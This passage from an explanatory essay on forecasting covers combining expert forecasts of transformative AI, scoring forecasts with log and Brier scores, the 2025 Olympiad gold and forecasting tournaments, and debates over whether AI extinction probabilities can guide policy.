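Disagreement alone supports a wide forecast, but not a smooth one. Averaging those two narrow forecasts gives one peak around 2030 and another around 2050, with only about a 0.1 percent chance for the whole period from 2036 to 2044. Ord thinks everyone's forecast should have roughly the same shape, with one early peak and a long tail. That conclusion also depends on his point that the individual forecasts are already broad and overlap.

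Some of the spread may also come from differing definitions, which are no reason to widen a forecast. Ord's definition is AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. But experts who use the same sources can make the same error, and then the true uncertainty is larger than the spread of their forecasts.

The argument applies to dates and quantities but is easy to misuse on yes-or-no questions. If half the experts give an event a 1 percent chance and half give it 3 percent, their disagreement supports an estimate of about 2 percent, not 50. That 2 percent already includes the uncertainty about which experts are right.

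A broad forecast should also respond to news. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. Someone who starts at that estimate and then sees evidence that is three times as likely if transformative AI will arrive within five years as if it won't should move to 43 percent. Ord offers the experts' disagreement only as a reason not to be too sure of a date, so their continued disagreement wouldn't justify staying at 20 percent despite the new evidence.

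## Scoring forecasts and learning from outcomes

When the year is over, Nadia and Tom will know whether the railway line opened. If it did, the outcome was six times as likely under Nadia's 60 percent as under Tom's 10 percent. If it didn't, the outcome was 2.25 times as likely under Tom's forecast (90 divided by 40). They can use this ratio like any other likelihood ratio, as evidence about which of them had the better figure. Its logarithm is the difference between their log scores.

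The ratio compares the two figures, not the reasoning behind them. Tom may have counted how often similar lines opened on time, while Nadia guessed. If the line opens on time, her figure scores better, but that is very weak evidence that guessing works better than counting.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google's model solved five of the six problems within the competition's time limit, and the coordinators who grade the students gave it 35 of 42 points (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI's model got the same score by solving the same five problems (Willison, 2025, in a blog post of the same title).

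Three years earlier, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance and domain experts 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The experts had therefore given what happened about 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had. A reader who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better figure should now think there is a 79 percent chance that the experts had it.

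Neither group did well, though. The experts' log score on this question was −2.5 and the superforecasters' was −3.8, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored −0.7. But one bad score doesn't prove that the experts' 8.6 percent was unreasonable in 2022, since events with that probability happen about one time in 12. If AI had missed gold, the result would have favoured the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.07.

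Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky had argued about the same event in November 2021. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts for an AI winning gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave it 8 percent and Yudkowsky at least 16. Yudkowsky's probability was about twice as high, which Christiano called one bit of credit. If AI had failed in all four years, Christiano would have earned only an eighth of a bit.

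Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other forecasts. His chance of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25 to perhaps 40 percent, and his chance of a very sudden leap in AI's abilities from 30 to 50. Writing this in advance made it harder to decide afterwards that the medal meant nothing. It also committed him to lowering both forecasts slightly if there was no medal. If a medal had an 8 percent chance and would raise his 2040 forecast from 25 percent to 40, its absence had to lower that forecast to about 23.7, because the two results, weighted by their probabilities, must average 25.

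The medal is weaker evidence of which of them understands AI better. Christiano first suggested that observers who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight if he won. One commenter thought the factor should be closer to 1.05, and Christiano agreed that doubling was too much, partly because he and Yudkowsky had each spent only a few hours on the question. If people with Yudkowsky's general outlook would have averaged 14 percent on this question, and people with Christiano's would have averaged 10, the medal favours Yudkowsky's outlook by only 1.4 to 1.

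Christiano had also given a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which under his rules was usually number 6. Both companies' models failed on number 6 in 2025, so this forecast did better than his 8 percent for gold. He based both forecasts on the intuition that the hardest Olympiad problems would be very difficult for machines.

Yudkowsky's 16 percent beat Christiano's forecast, but that doesn't make it a good one. A play-money market on the question stood at 58 percent until one trader bet it down to 40, and both figures would have scored better than his.

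### The tournament's first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI on four tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the Olympiad. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the result that occurred:

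| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

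Overall, the groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on such questions. The result is still a good reason to write down where the trend would lead before making a forecast, and to depart from it only for a specific reason.

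Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend. MacKay gives a mathematical reason why averaging forecasts helps. Under a proper score such as the Brier score, the average forecast does at least as well as the forecasters do on average. If the railway line opens, Nadia's Brier score is 0.16 and Tom's is 0.81, an average of 0.485, while their average forecast of 35 percent scores 0.42. If it doesn't open, their scores average 0.185 and the average forecast scores 0.12. The gain is 0.0625 either way, because it depends only on how far apart the two forecasts are.

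The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run risk deserve more trust, but all the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 were close to zero. This is a reason not to dismiss either side of the debate for its short-run record. It is weaker evidence that no link exists, because 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly.

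### How many questions it takes

Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70 percent of the time. One forecaster always says 70 percent and another always says 60. Each event that happens favours the first by 70/60, or 0.67 decibans. Each one that doesn't happen favours the second by 40/30, or 1.25 decibans. The average gain for the better forecaster is

**0.7 × 0.67 − 0.3 × 1.25 ≈ 0.094 decibans per question**

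Odds of 20 to 1 are 13 decibans, so it takes about 140 independent questions to reach them on average. The number depends heavily on how far apart the forecasters are:

| The other forecaster says | Questions needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 530 |
| 60% | 140 |
| 50% | 36 |
| 30% | 9 |

These are averages, and luck can reverse the result. After 140 questions, the forecaster who says 60 percent will have the better log score about 11 percent of the time. A judge would need about 475 questions to have a 95 percent chance of reaching odds of 20 to 1.

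Luck can also give the better forecaster a worse Brier score. MacKay calculates that a forecaster whose probabilities are always 10 percentage points off, on events with a true probability near 50 percent, has about a 16 percent chance of beating one who gives the true probabilities over 100 questions, and about a 2 percent chance over 400. Nobody knows the true probabilities in practice, so he also gives a test for comparing two forecasters. If their probabilities typically differ by 10 percentage points, their average Brier scores over 100 questions should differ by more than 0.02 before anyone concludes that one is better. MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that he was probably lucky.

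Large tournaments can also fail to identify the best forecasters. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of 100 questions. A forecaster with a typical error of 10 points beat one with a typical error of 15 about 78 percent of the time. But when 300 people took part, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won.

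The best forecasters in this simulation give nearly the same figures, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate people's estimates vary more, and with so many of them, someone's errors will by chance fall on the right side of most questions. The effect is weaker when even the best forecasters make substantial errors. Aldous also assumes that people's errors are independent, while real forecasters who read the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. The simulation is a good reason to doubt that a single victory shows skill, but it does little to discredit superforecasters who stayed accurate over several years and hundreds of questions.

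A prize for first place makes the results harder to interpret, because it rewards people for misstating their beliefs. Someone in third place near the end can win only by gambling on extreme forecasts. MacKay was leading in 2010 with a few matches left, and he made his forecasts more cautious than his actual beliefs to protect his lead.

A forecaster's own record is also useful for finding out what to change. Grouping forecasts by the figure stated splits the average Brier score into three parts:

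**Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error**

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and the forecaster can't change it. Resolution measures how well the groups separate likely events from unlikely ones. For the firm's 100 interviewees, uncertainty is 0.090. Separating the 26 whose referees got a call from the other 74 gives a resolution of 0.015, which lowers the score to 0.075. Someone who counts the call twice and says 64 percent for the 26 has the same resolution but a calibration error of 0.029, which raises their score to 0.104. That is worse than the 0.090 they would get by saying 10 percent for everyone. They should keep using calls to referees as evidence but give them less weight.

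### Questions that depend on each other

Multiplying the four ratios in the table of AI tests gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. That would be right if the tests were independent, but faster progress in language models raised the scores on all of them, so a forecaster who underestimated that progress would get all four wrong for the same reason. If the correlation between the results were 0.6, the four would be worth about 1.4 independent results, and a rough correction would reduce the ratio to about 4 to 1.

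In a survey at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, 421 people forecast AI progress for the coming year. Their median forecasts were very close on two of five benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together, so they don't provide five separate tests of a forecaster. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

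The forecasters also underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is what the companies would earn in a year at their current rate. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. The survey had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly based on revenue from August 2024 and was lower than the end-of-year figure of about $6.4 billion. If forecasters started from the survey's figure, they expected 3.4-fold growth, while actual growth was about 4.8-fold. In that case, the outdated starting figure accounts for a factor of 1.36 in the miss, and underestimated growth accounts for a factor of 1.4. Someone who attributed the whole miss to underestimating growth would overcorrect the following year.

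### Hindsight and changed wording

People who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it. Suppose Nadia had given the railway line 30 percent, but after it opened she remembers saying 60. She would calculate her Brier score as 0.16 instead of 0.49, and she would have no reason to ask what she missed. Hindsight also distorts how people judge others' forecasts. Once AI had won gold, an 8 percent forecast looked foolish to readers who had made no forecast in 2021.

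Ajeya Cotra avoided this problem by recording her forecasts for 2025 on December 13, 2024. After the outcomes were known, she reported in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too low for revenue. She still finished third of the 421.

A forecaster should write down the main reasons for a probability and what would change it. In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader wrote after the medal that they had lost track of which models of AI had led to the disagreement. The forecasts could still be scored, but it was harder to tell what to learn from the result.

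People can also change a question's meaning without noticing or admitting it. The original Olympiad challenge required developers to release the AI's code publicly before the competition. Yudkowsky noticed this in 2021 and said his 16 percent was for the technical ability alone. If he had dropped the condition only after the medal, it would have looked like an excuse, since Google planned to release its model later and only to some users. The challenge also had a time limit. Google's systems had taken two to three days on the 2024 problems, and a gold medal at that speed wouldn't have counted.

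A useful entry for the railway line might read: "I give a 60 percent chance that paying passengers can travel the whole line by December 31, according to the operator's timetable. My main reason is that the safety tests are on schedule. I would drop to 30 percent if they slip past September." Anyone can check later whether this happened, and Nadia can't decide in January that a ceremony with an empty train counts as an opening. If she corrects the wording during the year, she should keep the old version and the date of the change.

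Some questions become impossible to answer. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, and the median forecast was 40 percent. OpenAI then removed the category. The organisers counted the question as neither a yes nor a no, which was fair because the forecasts were about the rating, not whether the category would survive. Forecasters should agree on such a rule beforehand, because otherwise it is tempting to drop questions that are going against them.

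### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Good records help little in judging forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Those forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, and Astral Codex Ten points out that survival would provide hardly any evidence about whether 3 percent or 0.4 percent was the better forecast. It would favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.03 (99.6/97).

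Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't base decisions on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Probabilities usually come from past cases or from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a large asteroid because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to predict the damage. Extinction from AI has no closely similar past cases and no comparable theory, so forecasters rely on judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts gave at least 12 percent, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

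They add that a track record can't show who judges very small risks well. Their calculation compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who also knows it but never forecasts below 1 percent. If the two forecast different sets of events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart by log score and about a trillion by Brier score.

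These numbers exaggerate the difficulty, because luck on ordinary questions hides a difference that affects only the rare ones. The difference would be much easier to detect if both people forecast the same 300 independent events, each with a true chance of 1 in 10,000. There is a 97 percent chance that none of the events will happen, and that result is about 20 times as likely under the accurate figures as under the other forecaster's 1 percent. So a test can detect a habit of overestimating rare events. It still couldn't show that someone good at forecasting rare accidents is also good at forecasting extinction from AI, which is the stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

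Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. This is plausible, but one reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident, as they are, that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They do accept forecasts of AI milestones if the questions are precise. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply from a Metaculus employee, argues that probabilities belong in policy discussions alongside scenario planning, and that probabilities make it possible to hold forecasters to account.

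In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts separately about the evidence for a catastrophe and the evidence against it. In his example, you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so what Lohn calls the Belief in a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. A person asked for a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three faces seen has a star.

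The method divides a total of 1 among evidence for, evidence against, and ignorance. Lohn converts this to a probability by dividing the evidence for by the total evidence, leaving out ignorance. One expert might answer 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and another 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. Both answers convert to 25 percent, although the second expert admits to knowing almost nothing. The ignorance figure is useful to a government deciding whether to pay for more research, which is more likely to change the second expert's mind.

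The method is less useful for combining opinions. Suppose one expert is 15 percent certain of a catastrophe and another is 20 percent certain. If the rest of each expert's estimate represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 percent. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, their combined Belief is 3 or 4 percent, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can lead to strange results. A range can also leave a decision open. The traveller with the $500 appointment should take the train if its chance of running is above 90 percent, but the range between a Belief of 60 percent and a Plausibility of 98 percent includes chances both above and below 90.

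Alexander defends stating a probability as a single number in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He compares a fair coin, a coin biased toward an unknown side, and an unknown process whose two outcomes someone has arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". The right probability of heads is 50 percent in all three cases, even though a person knows much more about the fair coin. He argues that a probability expresses the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind it can ask. He also thinks that people who call the future of AI unknowable know more than they admit. If they knew nothing, they should give catastrophe a 50 percent chance, but most would object that few technologies have come close to destroying the world.

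Alexander's single figure is enough for a decision made today. Lohn's extra questions help predict how far the figure will move when new evidence arrives, as with the two people who both put a coin's chance of heads at 50 percent and then saw ten heads. A forecaster can give both in ordinary language, for example "3 percent, but I could easily be at 1 or 10 after another year of evidence."

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that probabilities for unique events make sense in principle, but they object to using these particular ones to justify costly policies. How much that matters depends on the policy. Suppose one group gives a $1 trillion disaster a 0.4 percent chance, another gives it 3 percent, and a government can halve the risk. Halving it is worth $2 billion by the first estimate and $15 billion by the second. Both groups should support the policy if it costs less than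 $2 billion, and neither should if it costs more than $15 billion. The government has to decide which estimate to trust only if the cost falls between those amounts.
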